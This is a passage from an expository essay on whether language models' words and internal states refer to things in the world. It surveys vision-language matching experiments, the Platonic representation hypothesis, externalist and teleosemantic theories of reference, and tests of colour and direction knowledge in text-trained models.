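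If the distance between "dog" and "car" is changed to 4 for both the words and the pictures, cats and dogs are equally far from cars. Exchanging them then makes no difference to the fit, so no computation could determine which group is which. Adding another item may break the tie. A wolf could do this because it is more like a dog than like a cat.

More items also make the search harder. With N items there are N! possible assignments (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), which is 6 for three items, about 3.6 million for ten and about 8 × 10⁴⁷ for forty. The number of distances to compare also grows, from 3 for three items to 45 for ten and 780 for forty. With a large vocabulary, the distances could therefore determine the correct assignment very precisely, but a computer might still be unable to find it.

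In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019), Roads and Love investigated whether real concepts have this kind of structure. They made one set of vectors from which words occur together in text, and others from which things occur together in images and in audio. They then scored possible matchings between sets by how well the similarities within one set correlated with those within the other. Ramidi and Scharp report that the score became a better guide to the correct matching as the number of concepts grew. However, one has to identify the things in an image before counting which of them occur together, so the study did not start from raw pixels.

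Ramidi and Scharp also describe a simulation of early word learning by Aho and colleagues. The simulated learner knew a few pairs of words and images. Given two new words and two new images, it chose the pairing that best fitted their similarities to what it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time when it knew about 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83, compared with 50% for guessing. It also did better if it acquired its first concepts in roughly the order that children do.

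Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, did start from pixels and used no known pairs. They tested more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. For each category, such as "cat" or "truck", they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures and a language model's vectors for several short texts. A program then searched for the pairing of picture averages with text averages that gave the smallest overall mismatch in distances, as in the example above.

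The best results came from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels or captions. With DINOv2 and one language model, the program correctly matched 80% of the categories in a standard set of ten. With another language model and different pictures of the same categories, it matched all ten. Random assignment would get 10% right. The program had to find the exact best fit, because assignments that fitted fairly well were often wrong. In one comparison, an older method that never reached the best fit matched only 38% of the categories, while the best fit matched all of them.

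Schnaus and colleagues also had good results with larger sets, especially those with fewer than forty categories. But they selected these categories because their relations were similar in the two spaces, and that selection requires the correct answers. So the results show that some larger sets can be matched, but not that a typical one can. In a harder test with the original ten categories, they had a program sort the pictures into groups by itself before matching the groups with words. This labelled at best 51.1% of the pictures correctly.

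These experiments come close to the test with English text and unrelated photographs that Bender and Koller called ridiculous. The matching program's task was easier, because it received a short list of words and exactly one group of pictures for each. Still, the results show that text can contain information about which pictures a word goes with, even when nobody has linked the text to the pictures.

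### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If researchers already have some pictures with their captions, they can instead look for a simple way to convert one space into the other. In a 2022 study cited in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map. The map turns a picture's vector v into Wv + b, so each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in v, plus a constant. The language model could then caption images and answer questions about them fairly well. A linear map is too simple to do much recognition itself, so its success suggests that the two models already organised things in similar ways. But the researchers had to train the map, so the language model did not find the connection by itself.

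Huh and colleagues proposed that this resemblance is part of a trend. They hypothesize that as neural networks get larger and learn to do more things, they converge on the same statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Pictures and text are like the shadows, and according to the hypothesis, the networks recover the reality that casts them.

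To measure the resemblance, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image i, they found the k = 10 images whose vectors were nearest in a vision model, and the 10 captions nearest to its own caption in a language model. If N_img(i) and N_text(i) are these two sets of neighbours, the score is the average, over all i, of

|N_img(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k.

A score of 1 means that the two models always choose the same neighbours, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, but the highest score was only about 0.16, which means between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues did not settle whether the gap between that score and 1 is noise or a real difference.

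They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Imagine a world made up of separate events, each of which has exactly one picture and exactly one description. For two events a and b, define

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. The pictures of a and b then occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. If one network learns these values from pictures and another learns them from descriptions, both end up with the same similarities. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for networks that learn by predicting one view of something from another. If the two media depict the same world and the training pairs link the same states of it, the networks' solutions coincide up to a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged.

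Real pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. "The cat is asleep" fits many photographs, and Huh and colleagues themselves give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that is hard to convey in a picture. They accept that their mathematical argument strictly holds only in the idealised case, but still infer that language models would achieve some visual grounding without any paired data.

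### How close is the resemblance?

Later studies have found that the resemblance is real but rougher than the hypothesis suggests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with a model's size even when there is no relationship to find. Longer vectors produce more chance agreement on many of these measures. Deeper models also have more layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best-matching pair, more layers mean more opportunities for a high score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling which caption belonged to which image and counting only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but there was still significant agreement between models in which items were neighbours.

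Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 images, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only vehicles there. With millions of images, a vision model can find other cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language models stayed stable only if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which keeps the test coarse.

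Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend when tests of reasoning and knowledge were the measure of ability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered the trend by using better captions. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with a vision model was 0.66 across 21 models, and it was still 0.59 after they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement between language and vision models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. However, they used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their results do not resolve the objection about fine detail.

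Findings also differ on how simple a map between language and vision representations can be. Using a different method of comparison, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) find that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they expect it to persist as models grow. The two results may be compatible, since a map can be accurate enough to produce useful captions without being exact.

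The missing detail matters for determining what words refer to. Coarse agreement is probably enough to tell the word for cats from the word for cars. But in the three-item example, only the difference between 4 and 3.5 keeps "cat" and "dog" from being swapped, and vision and language models agree least about small differences like that.

### Too many worlds fit

The matching experiments compare two spaces that researchers have chosen in advance, but the world does not come with a list of distances. The idea that structure alone fixes reference therefore faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman made against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Russell had held that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things can have any structure, because one can always define suitable relations among them.

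We can define a relation called "gap" among a spoon, the Moon and the Eiffel Tower by listing its values: 1 between the spoon and the Moon, 4 between the spoon and the tower, and 3.5 between the Moon and the tower. Under this relation, the objects have exactly the same structure as "cat", "dog" and "car". If reference required only that some relation among the objects have the right structure, "cat" would refer to the spoon just as much as to cats. We could then learn little more from the structure of a vocabulary than how many things there must be.

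The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1980 that the same problem affects whole theories, however many true sentences they contain. Suppose we pair every object in the world with another, and the pairing sends a cat called Tom to the Moon. If "Tom" now names the Moon, and "is asleep" applies to whatever the pairing assigns to sleeping things, then "Tom is asleep" is true exactly when it was true before. The same holds for every other sentence, so more text cannot rule out the scrambled interpretation. Adding a wolf, which may break a tie between cats and dogs, does not help here because the pairing scrambles the wolf as well.

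The usual reply, which the philosopher David Lewis developed, is that only some relations are eligible. "Gap" is an arbitrary list, whereas being the same species or having a similar shape marks a real similarity between things. If words can refer only by way of such relations, "cat" can no longer refer to the spoon. This is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that structure alone fixes reference, because which relations are eligible is a further fact about the world.

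It is also hard to say what makes a relation eligible. Ramidi and Scharp discuss an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "Grue" has a more complicated definition than "green" only if we start from "green" and "blue". If we start from "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs the more complicated definition, so simplicity of definition can't decide between them by itself. Huh and colleagues suggest that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions. That might explain why different networks settle on similar relations, but not why a word refers to the things those relations pick out.

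### Who makes the match?

Suppose everyone agrees on which relations are eligible, and a program correctly matches "cat" with pictures of cats. The program does this by comparing two spaces, but the language model had access to only one of them, and it produces the same sentences whether or not anyone runs the program.

An observer may therefore be able to recover the match even if the model itself doesn't use it. The results of Schnaus and colleagues support the claim that observers can recover it, at least for small sets of everyday categories. These results weaken Bender and Koller's premise that form carries too little information to connect words with the world, but they provide much less evidence that a language model makes any such connection.

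Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain why a match is not enough, using a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that responds to dogs also responds to a certain pattern of light on the retina, and sometimes to a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't determine whether the state represents dogs, the pattern of light, or anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. Until that is settled, one can't say that the state's response to the horse is a mistake. Measures of similarity between networks have the same limitation, since they compare patterns of response. Landau and Keren favour theories on which a state's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, and they recommend studying the mechanisms inside models to find out how that happens.

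The system built by Merullo and colleagues meets part of this requirement. To caption a converted picture, its language model uses states that it learned from text. But the model could process the picture only because the trained map connected the picture to those states.

Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving Bender and Koller's octopus a camera and enough time to make the connection itself. The octopus builds a space of images from the camera and tries out ways of fitting that space to the islanders' language. Once it finds a good fit, it could work out what coconuts look like without ever having seen one. But this octopus no longer learns from text alone. It is also unclear whether finding the fit made its words refer to things or only showed the octopus what they already referred to.

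### Adding a causal condition

Ramidi and Scharp's own account does not rely on structure alone. Their Representational Alignment Hypothesis is that vectors learned separately from different languages and media share a common structure. They take no position on whether this structure is growing, accurate, or becoming more accurate, and they reject the claim, which they attribute to Huh and colleagues, that it represents reality at the most fundamental level. One of their reasons is that "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents and monsters, although there are no dragons for this structure to reflect.

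They explain the shared structure by its causes. Patterns in people's experience cause corresponding patterns in the texts, pictures and recordings they make. On this view, a language model's words have meaning if the patterns among them match patterns in the world and were "caused in the right way". Individual words such as "dragon" need not refer to anything, as long as they belong to a system that arose in this way.

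The causal condition answers Newman's objection, because spoons and the Eiffel Tower had little to do with how people came to use the word "cat". It would also settle the case in which cats and dogs are equally far from cars, because cats led people to write "cat", even if the distances are the same for both animals. But if causes can determine reference where structure can't, it is no longer clear how much the structure contributes. Ramidi and Scharp only sketch what the right kind of causation would be. They need a fuller account, because a dog that chases a cat up a tree also causes people to write the word "cat".

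## Can a model's words refer through the people who wrote its training text?

Since the 1970s, philosophers of language have had a fuller account of the kind of causal connection that lets a name refer to something, and several have recently applied it to language models.

### How "Peano" refers to Peano

Suppose a student has heard only one thing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic named after him. Richard Dedekind discovered them first. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who made the example famous, thought that a student who says "Peano discovered the axioms" is plainly talking about Peano and is wrong about him. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, the student would instead be talking about Dedekind, and would be right.

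Kripke explained this with a chain of speakers. Peano's parents gave him the name, other people learned it from them, and eventually a teacher passed it on to the student. When the student uses the name, it refers to the man at the start of the chain, however little the student knows about him. This is a form of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

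According to Kripke, a new speaker joins a name's chain only if they intend to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Someone who hears about Napoleon, likes the name and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks this intention and is no longer talking about the emperor.

### Can a language model join the chain?

In 2024, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen extended this account to the output of language models. Bender and Koller had treated training text as bare form, but Mandelkern and Linzen reply that its strings have histories, since people wrote "Peano" because of earlier uses that lead back to the man. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, the physicist Joo Yull Rhee summarises their view as holding that reference depends mainly on the links between a community's use of a word and its referent, not on what one speaker believes, has experienced or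 can tell apart. A model that has never met Peano is then no less able to refer to him than the student is. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude only that such a history may be enough for a model's words to refer.

Kripke's condition about intentions is one reason for caution, because it is unclear whether a language model intends anything. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that generated text can inherit reference from training data through a "reference-sustaining mechanism". He defends this at least for proper names and "paradigm terms", roughly words like "tiger" whose reference people fix by examples. Training might partly substitute for intentions. A model that began to use "Napoleon" mainly for an aardvark would predict human text badly, and training would correct it.

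But a far simpler program also stays close to human usage. It could just count how often each word follows another in a library, then string words together at random in those proportions. If "Peano" in its output refers to Peano, then reference is easy to achieve and is almost no evidence about the program. An externalist can accept this, because on this account the word gets its reference from the public language it belongs to.

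### Libraries and new names

In 2024, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald gave the name "bibliotechnism" to the view that language models are like libraries, which contain books about things but don't think about anything. One difficulty for this view is that a library holds only sentences that people wrote, whereas a model produces new ones. Lederman and Mahowald reply that new text can get its meaning from the human-written text it is based on. For example, "Peano never owned an aardvark" is about Peano even if nobody has written it before, because people had already given its words a use.

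They find new names harder to explain. Suppose a model working on a company's software finds a fault that nobody had noticed, calls it "the Tuesday bug", and later reports that it has fixed the Tuesday bug. Its report seems to be about that fault. But nobody had used the name before the model did, so no chain of earlier uses links it to the fault through the training text.

The model might have introduced the name with a description made of old words, such as "the fault that stops invoices on Tuesdays", which could then pick out the fault. But something still has to make the new name stand for what the description picks out. When a person coins a name, their intention does this. Lederman and Mahowald note that the difficulty would disappear if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if they explain its behaviour well,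 and this does not require consciousness. Someone who rejects that view could say that the engineers give the name its reference when they read the report. The name would then be parasitic in Harnad's sense, even if the older words around it are not.

### Words in the output and states inside the model

All of these accounts concern words in the output, which can refer regardless of what happens inside the system that produced them. A program that prints a random page from a biography of Peano prints a name that refers to Peano, though nothing in the program is about him. Conversely, a state in an animal's visual system can represent an edge even though the animal has no language.

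Harnad asked how meaning could be intrinsic to a system, so an account of how public words refer leaves much of his question open. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore begin with the model's internal states. They argue that if a state is about cats and helps cause the model to output the word "cat", the word gets meaning from that state as well as from readers. They do not claim that the model understands the word.

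"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five senses of grounding and argues that only referential grounding can solve the problem, because the others connect one representation with another. Linking the word "football" to a stored pattern of kicking movements does not explain what makes the pattern about kicking. If the pattern is about kicking because it resembles kicking, then the resemblance connects it to the world, rather than the link between word and pattern. The same question applies to entries in a database and to the assumptions two people share in conversation. The paper allows an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

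This treats Harnad's proposal a little too quickly, because he asked for the ability to recognise and handle actual things, not just a link to a stored pattern. According to Rhee, the version published in February 2026 also recognises sensorimotor grounding, meaning direct contact between sensors and the world, but denies that referential grounding needs it.

### Two conditions for being about something

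The published version takes its conditions from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what the state is for. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a state refers to something in the world if

1. it stands in suitable causal-informational relations to that thing, and
2. a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.

Smoke meets part of the first condition. Fire causes smoke, so smoke carries information about fire. But every effect carries information about its causes, so if this were enough, almost everything would represent something. In their 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that for a state to represent something, the system must also use it because of the information it carries. For instance, cells early in the visual system respond to edges, and later stages use their activity to find food.

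The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the edges of a triangle where none exist, and their edge-detecting cells respond. If the cells represented whatever set them off, this response could not be a mistake. It is a mistake because the cells' function is to detect edges. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping led earlier hearts to persist, and a heart that stops has failed at that function. Likewise, edge-detecting cells have their function because evolution kept them for detecting edges.

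The first condition is easier for language models to meet. People write about the world they deal with, so their text carries traces of it, and training passes those traces on to the model. The order of words can also mirror the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". The model's links to the world are indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

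Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that this dependence on people does not make the meaning parasitic. A model would depend on people for how its states came to be about uranium, whereas a word in a closed book depends on people to be about anything at all. This distinction depends on the second condition, because a long causal chain also leads from uranium to the ink in a chemistry textbook.

### How training could give a state its function

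A language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and success at this task depends only on text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument requires that training give some of the model's states a further function, whose success depends on how things are outside the text.

Their clearest case is fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developers then train the language model to score well with that network. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the second network. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it lowers

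−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a constant that helps to control how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour.

Suppose a model is asked how many toes a cat has on each front paw. The usual number is five, and the raters prefer "five" to "four". The model initially gives "five" a probability of 0.2 and "four" a probability of 0.4. With β = 1, the loss is about 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities, the loss falls to about 0.22. Training tends to preserve internal states that help the model get the number right. The argument is that these states' success depends on cats' paws, so they acquire the function of carrying information about cats. A model that still makes mistakes can have such states, since a state can have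 a function without always performing it successfully.

But the formula has no term for paws. Cats affect the result only through the rater's choice of which answer to label y⁺, so a rater who believed that cats have four toes on each front paw would have trained the model to answer "four".

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text can be enough by itself in some domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations to describe. Suppose, as an idealised example, that people can describe each of a thousand situations with the same thousand phrasings. A network that memorised every combination would need a million entries, while one that represented situations and phrasings separately would need about two thousand. Training a network to predict text therefore favours internal states that track the situation being described.

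Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in the network's activity that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in that activity, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so the network uses this encoding to predict moves.

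The Othello result is strong evidence for the use of an internal model, but weaker evidence for reference to anything outside text. The list of moves completely determines an Othello position, so the position could count as a summary of the list. Text about cats does not determine the facts about cats in this way. For many of the training games, a computer had picked legal moves at random, and there was no physical board. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves expect the argument to hold only in limited domains.

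Coelho Mollo and Millière's third route is learning within a prompt. If a prompt pairs several colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, a model can often supply the numbers for another colour word, although its parameters do not change. Experiments by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues suggest that some networks do this by reducing their error on the examples step by step as they process them. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that the examples can set a standard outside language, and that the process selects patterns of activity that meet it. This stretches the idea of selection furthest, because the selected pattern lasts only for that computation, whereas an edge-detecting cell exists today because edge detection helped earlier animals.

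Coelho Mollo and Millière have shifted their emphasis since the first preprint of April 2023. In its abstract, they singled out models fine-tuned with human feedback as the ones likely to overcome the problem. In the 2025 revision, they treat this method as one kind of preference tuning among several and give a separate argument from pre-training, the initial training on text. In the published abstract, they make the general claim that language models can meet both conditions, without naming a training method. In their later blog post, they still call the argument from fine-tuning their most straightforward one.

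### An internal state that tracks cats

Suppose researchers find a feature for cats in a model. A feature is a direction in the model's activity that responds to one recognisable concept. This one becomes active for "cat", "tabby" and the French "chat", and also for "She purred and clawed the sofa", which names no animal.

The feature plausibly carries information about cats. Cats purr and claw sofas, so people wrote that they do, and training on that text led the model to connect the two descriptions. When a user writes about a pet that purrs and claws the sofa, a cat has usually caused the description. To check that the model uses this information, researchers could weaken the feature and see whether the model becomes less likely to say that the pet might catch mice. If nothing changed, that would suggest the feature carries information that the model doesn't use.

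The harder step is to show what training selected the feature for. Pre-training kept it because it improved predictions in many contexts. It may have done so by tracking cats, which are what those contexts have in common, or by tracking a way of talking that people use for real cats, the Cheshire Cat and cartoon cats alike. The training loss would be the same either way. Fine-tuning for accuracy favours the first explanation, because it rewards true answers about cats' paws over answers that merely sound like things people write about cats.

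The feature's function determines what counts as an error. Suppose the feature also becomes active for "CAT scan". This is a misrepresentation if its function is to track cats, but it isn't an error if its function is only to improve predictions and the activation doesn't make them worse.

Landau and Keren took this problem, about states that respond to dogs and badly lit horses, from Fodor. In a footnote to the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such worries about exact content misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be fair if the aim is to explain behaviour in general, but it is less satisfying when the question is whether the state is about animals or text. In their blog post, they also suggest that models may have content that does not match human concepts, so the feature might be about something that only partly overlaps with cats.

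### Is fine-tuning enough?

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to give a model states that are about things, since models were already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states are about anything, since some simple organisms have meaningful states and a complex system might have none.

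Schüle (2024) raises a related doubt in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*. He believes that fine-tuning mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged, and he points out that earlier GPT models showed similar semantic abilities without fine-tuning. If he is right, fine-tuning leaves the model's cat feature much the same.

But a feature can gain a function without changing. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and natural selection could then preserve them for flight. Fine-tuning could likewise preserve a feature because it helps the model give true answers, but the feature might also survive because fine-tuning hardly affected it. Applying the argument to a particular feature would require evidence that the feature contributed to answers raters preferred, and that training would have altered it if it hadn't.

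Because their account depends on history, Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that two identical networks can differ in whether their states refer. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained network whose random starting values happen to match those of a trained model exactly. It would have the same features and produce the same answers as the trained model, but its states would not be about anything, because nothing selected them. Brief further training could begin to give them functions. On this view, no test of a model's behaviour or internal activity can establish reference by itself, since the Swamp LLM would pass it too.

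### Cojocariu on borrowed selection

Cojocariu argues in a 2026 article that teleosemantics works for animals because the world that an animal's visual cells represent also selects those cells, and the animal itself suffers from its errors. A frog whose visual cells mistake shadows for flies goes hungry. Language models, in Cojocariu's view, lack this direct link to the world because training selects them for producing suitable text. Even when raters reward accuracy, they are scoring a piece of writing, so the model's connection to the world comes from the raters.

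The example of the cat's toes supports Cojocariu's description of what passes between rater and model, but it doesn't settle whether borrowing rules out reference. A pupil may learn about uranium from a teacher who marks answers right or wrong, and may never encounter any. The pupil's thoughts are still about uranium, even though the teacher's judgement selected the answers. Cojocariu could reply, as Harnad would, that the pupil already has experience of other things, but then the objection rests on that experience and not on who selected the answers.

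He also distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly because they stop firing when it is removed. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's parameters, but no fire controls the model's activity while it generates text about fire. He illustrates this with settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers' language soon adapts to the low gravity and to the fact that nobody can breathe outside. The model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

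The model's advice would be dangerously wrong because it is about conditions on Earth. Cojocariu himself compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars, which would still represent Earth. The example shows that the model does not track its present surroundings. People's thoughts about ancient Rome don't change with what happens in front of them either, so reference cannot always require coupling to present surroundings. A system's first references might still require it.

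Cojocariu also uses the example of a photograph of a cat. The photograph preserves the layout of the scene, and a cat caused it, yet he thinks nobody would say that it refers to the cat. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree that the photograph represents nothing to itself, because it does not use the information it contains. Cojocariu then compares language models to an AI-generated picture of a cat, which he describes as having no causal contact with any cat. This is hard to reconcile with his acceptance that a real causal chain connects the world to a model's parameters, since image generators also learn from photographs of real cats. Their pictures usually lack a link to one particular cat, but the general word "cat" doesn't need one.

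He himself thinks that grounding belongs to organisms. A child has seen, touched and been scratched by cats before learning the word, and the word attaches to that experience. He concludes that tests conducted in language cannot distinguish such grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. This follows easily if grounding consists of lived experience. But Coelho Mollo and Millière use "grounding" for a relation that could hold without any experience, so the objection defeats their argument only if they are wrong about that.

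### Harnad's reply

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a blog post, Harnad responds to the abstract of the first preprint, having only skimmed the paper. He repeats that indirect grounding through language presupposes some direct grounding. A correspondent had suggested that a model might learn about the whole world the way people blind from birth learn a great deal about colour, from what others tell them. Harnad answers that blind people understand those descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience.

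He also denies that vectors make a difference, since the numbers in a computer are arbitrary symbols too. He thinks a robot would have a chance of meaning what it says if it could recognise and manipulate the referents of a minimal set of words, on a human scale.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Harnad asks when words mean something to the system that uses them, and says he doesn't really know what "intrinsic meaning" means. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask when a state is about something, and they say this is true of states in edge-detecting cells, even though the cells understand nothing. A model could meet their two conditions without meeting Harnad's, because its words might still mean nothing to it.

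They do disagree about whether a system's first connections to the world can run through other people. Harnad's dictionary argument concerns a learner who has to understand definitions. Training instead adjusts a network according to whether it succeeds, and on the teleosemantic account, the network needs no prior meanings for this to work. If that account is right, a model can escape the circle of definitions without using senses of its own. In his reply, Harnad offers no separate argument against this.

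### How would a model use inherited reference?

In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee accepts the externalist idea that reference can pass through language, but he allows language models at most a derivative form of reference. He thinks a chain of uses leaves out too much. Someone who can talk about Paris can tell the French city from the one in Texas, accept corrections, and recognise when a conversation has returned to it. Rhee calls the structure of descriptions, memories, inferences and practices behind such abilities a "referential profile". People build theirs partly from perception and feeling, while a model has only the traces these leave in text.

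He then asks how such a profile could exist as numbers. One of the places he points to is the step that produces the next word. In simplified form, a model gives each word w a vector u_w, summarises the context in another vector h, and computes

p(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σᵥ exp(u_v · h),

where the sum covers every word v in the vocabulary. Suppose that "Seine" has the vector (1, 0) and "Dallas" has (0, 1). If a text about Paris, France, produces h = (2, 0), then "Seine" scores 2 and "Dallas" scores 0, which makes "Seine" about 7.4 times as likely. If a text about Paris, Texas, produces h = (0, 2), the odds are reversed. The word "Paris" is the same in both texts, and the context brings out different parts of what the model has learned.

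In real models, a profile would be spread over many numbers that also help encode other profiles. Rhee cites features that respond to particular entities as indirect evidence that such profiles exist and affect the output. He does not conclude from them that models refer as people do.

Rhee's numerical account explains how a model could use a name consistently, which the chain of speakers does not, but it doesn't explain what makes the name refer to one thing and not another. A model can have an equally detailed profile for Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, and the Swamp LLM would have the same numbers as its trained twin. Rhee traces reference back to what people do in the world, so his account still needs either a chain of speakers or a history of selection to connect "Paris" with the city.

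## What do text-trained models know about how things look, sound and feel?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition for reference is that a model's internal states carry information about the world. Colours, sounds and textures are a hard test of this condition, because a text-trained model can learn about them only from what people have written. Researchers have several ways to measure this knowledge without asking a model to draw.

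### Colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three models trained only on text. They compared the models' vectors for 18 common colour words with the positions of those colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. Its axes run from dark to light, from green to red, and from blue to yellow. To place a word such as "orange" in this space, they used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and averaged the positions of the samples that people had called orange.

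Abdou and colleagues then checked whether colours that look alike also have similar vectors. For example, red and orange look more alike than red and blue, so their vectors should be more similar too. They compared the two similarity rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every comparison and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. BERT and ELECTRA scored about 0.25 at their best layers when given colour words in sentences. Ignoring ties, this means the rankings agreed on about five comparisons in eight. The correlation was no longer significant when the colours were shuffled, so the modest resemblance is not just chance.

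Scores were much higher when Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to positions in CIELAB. The best maps explained about three-quarters of the variation in colour, beyond what maps fitted to shuffled colours explained. But vectors made by counting which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72, almost as well as the models. The high scores may come from how the researchers represented each colour sample. They averaged the vectors of all the names that people had given it, so a sample that most people called blue and some called green got a vector between the two. These names already contain a lot of information about the colour, so a map could score well even if the vectors for "blue" and "green" contained very little. The comparison of rankings is therefore better evidence about the models.

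### Rotated worlds

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested whether a few examples could connect a whole family of words to positions in a space. It used four sizes of GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, none of which had been trained on images. For directions, the prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, and a grid with the 1 in its top right corner was labelled "northeast". For colours, it contained labelled RGB codes such as (255, 0, 0) for red, where the numbers give the amounts of red, green and blue light. The model then had to label a new grid or code. In a harder version, the right answer was a word missing from the examples, so a model might be given examples of "north" and "east" and have to identify "south".

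The web is full of tables that pair colour names with RGB codes, so a model could succeed by remembering them. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick also tested the models in rotated worlds. Suppose we give the compass a quarter turn clockwise, so that the examples label the right-hand edge of the grid "north" and the bottom edge "east". Someone who knows how the directions relate can work out that "south" is now the left-hand edge, but someone who has only memorised that south is at the bottom will get it wrong. Patel and Pavlick rotated the space of colours in the same way, so that "red" labelled a different colour but kept its relations to the other names. They also made random worlds, where they scattered the names, which destroyed these relations.

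The table shows how often GPT-3's first answer was right when the examples had left out the word:

| Words | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world | Guessing among words of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

GPT-3 did almost as well in the rotated worlds as in the original one, so it must have used the relations among the words rather than only recalling particular pairs of names and positions. The control doesn't show where GPT-3 learned those relations. A model trained on many tables of colour codes could have learned from them how the colours are arranged, and that knowledge would still be useful after a rotation.

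The scores are also low. GPT-3 did better with three attempts, finding the right direction word at least 60% of the time, but the scoring was generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The GPT-2 models did no better than guessing on the direction words.

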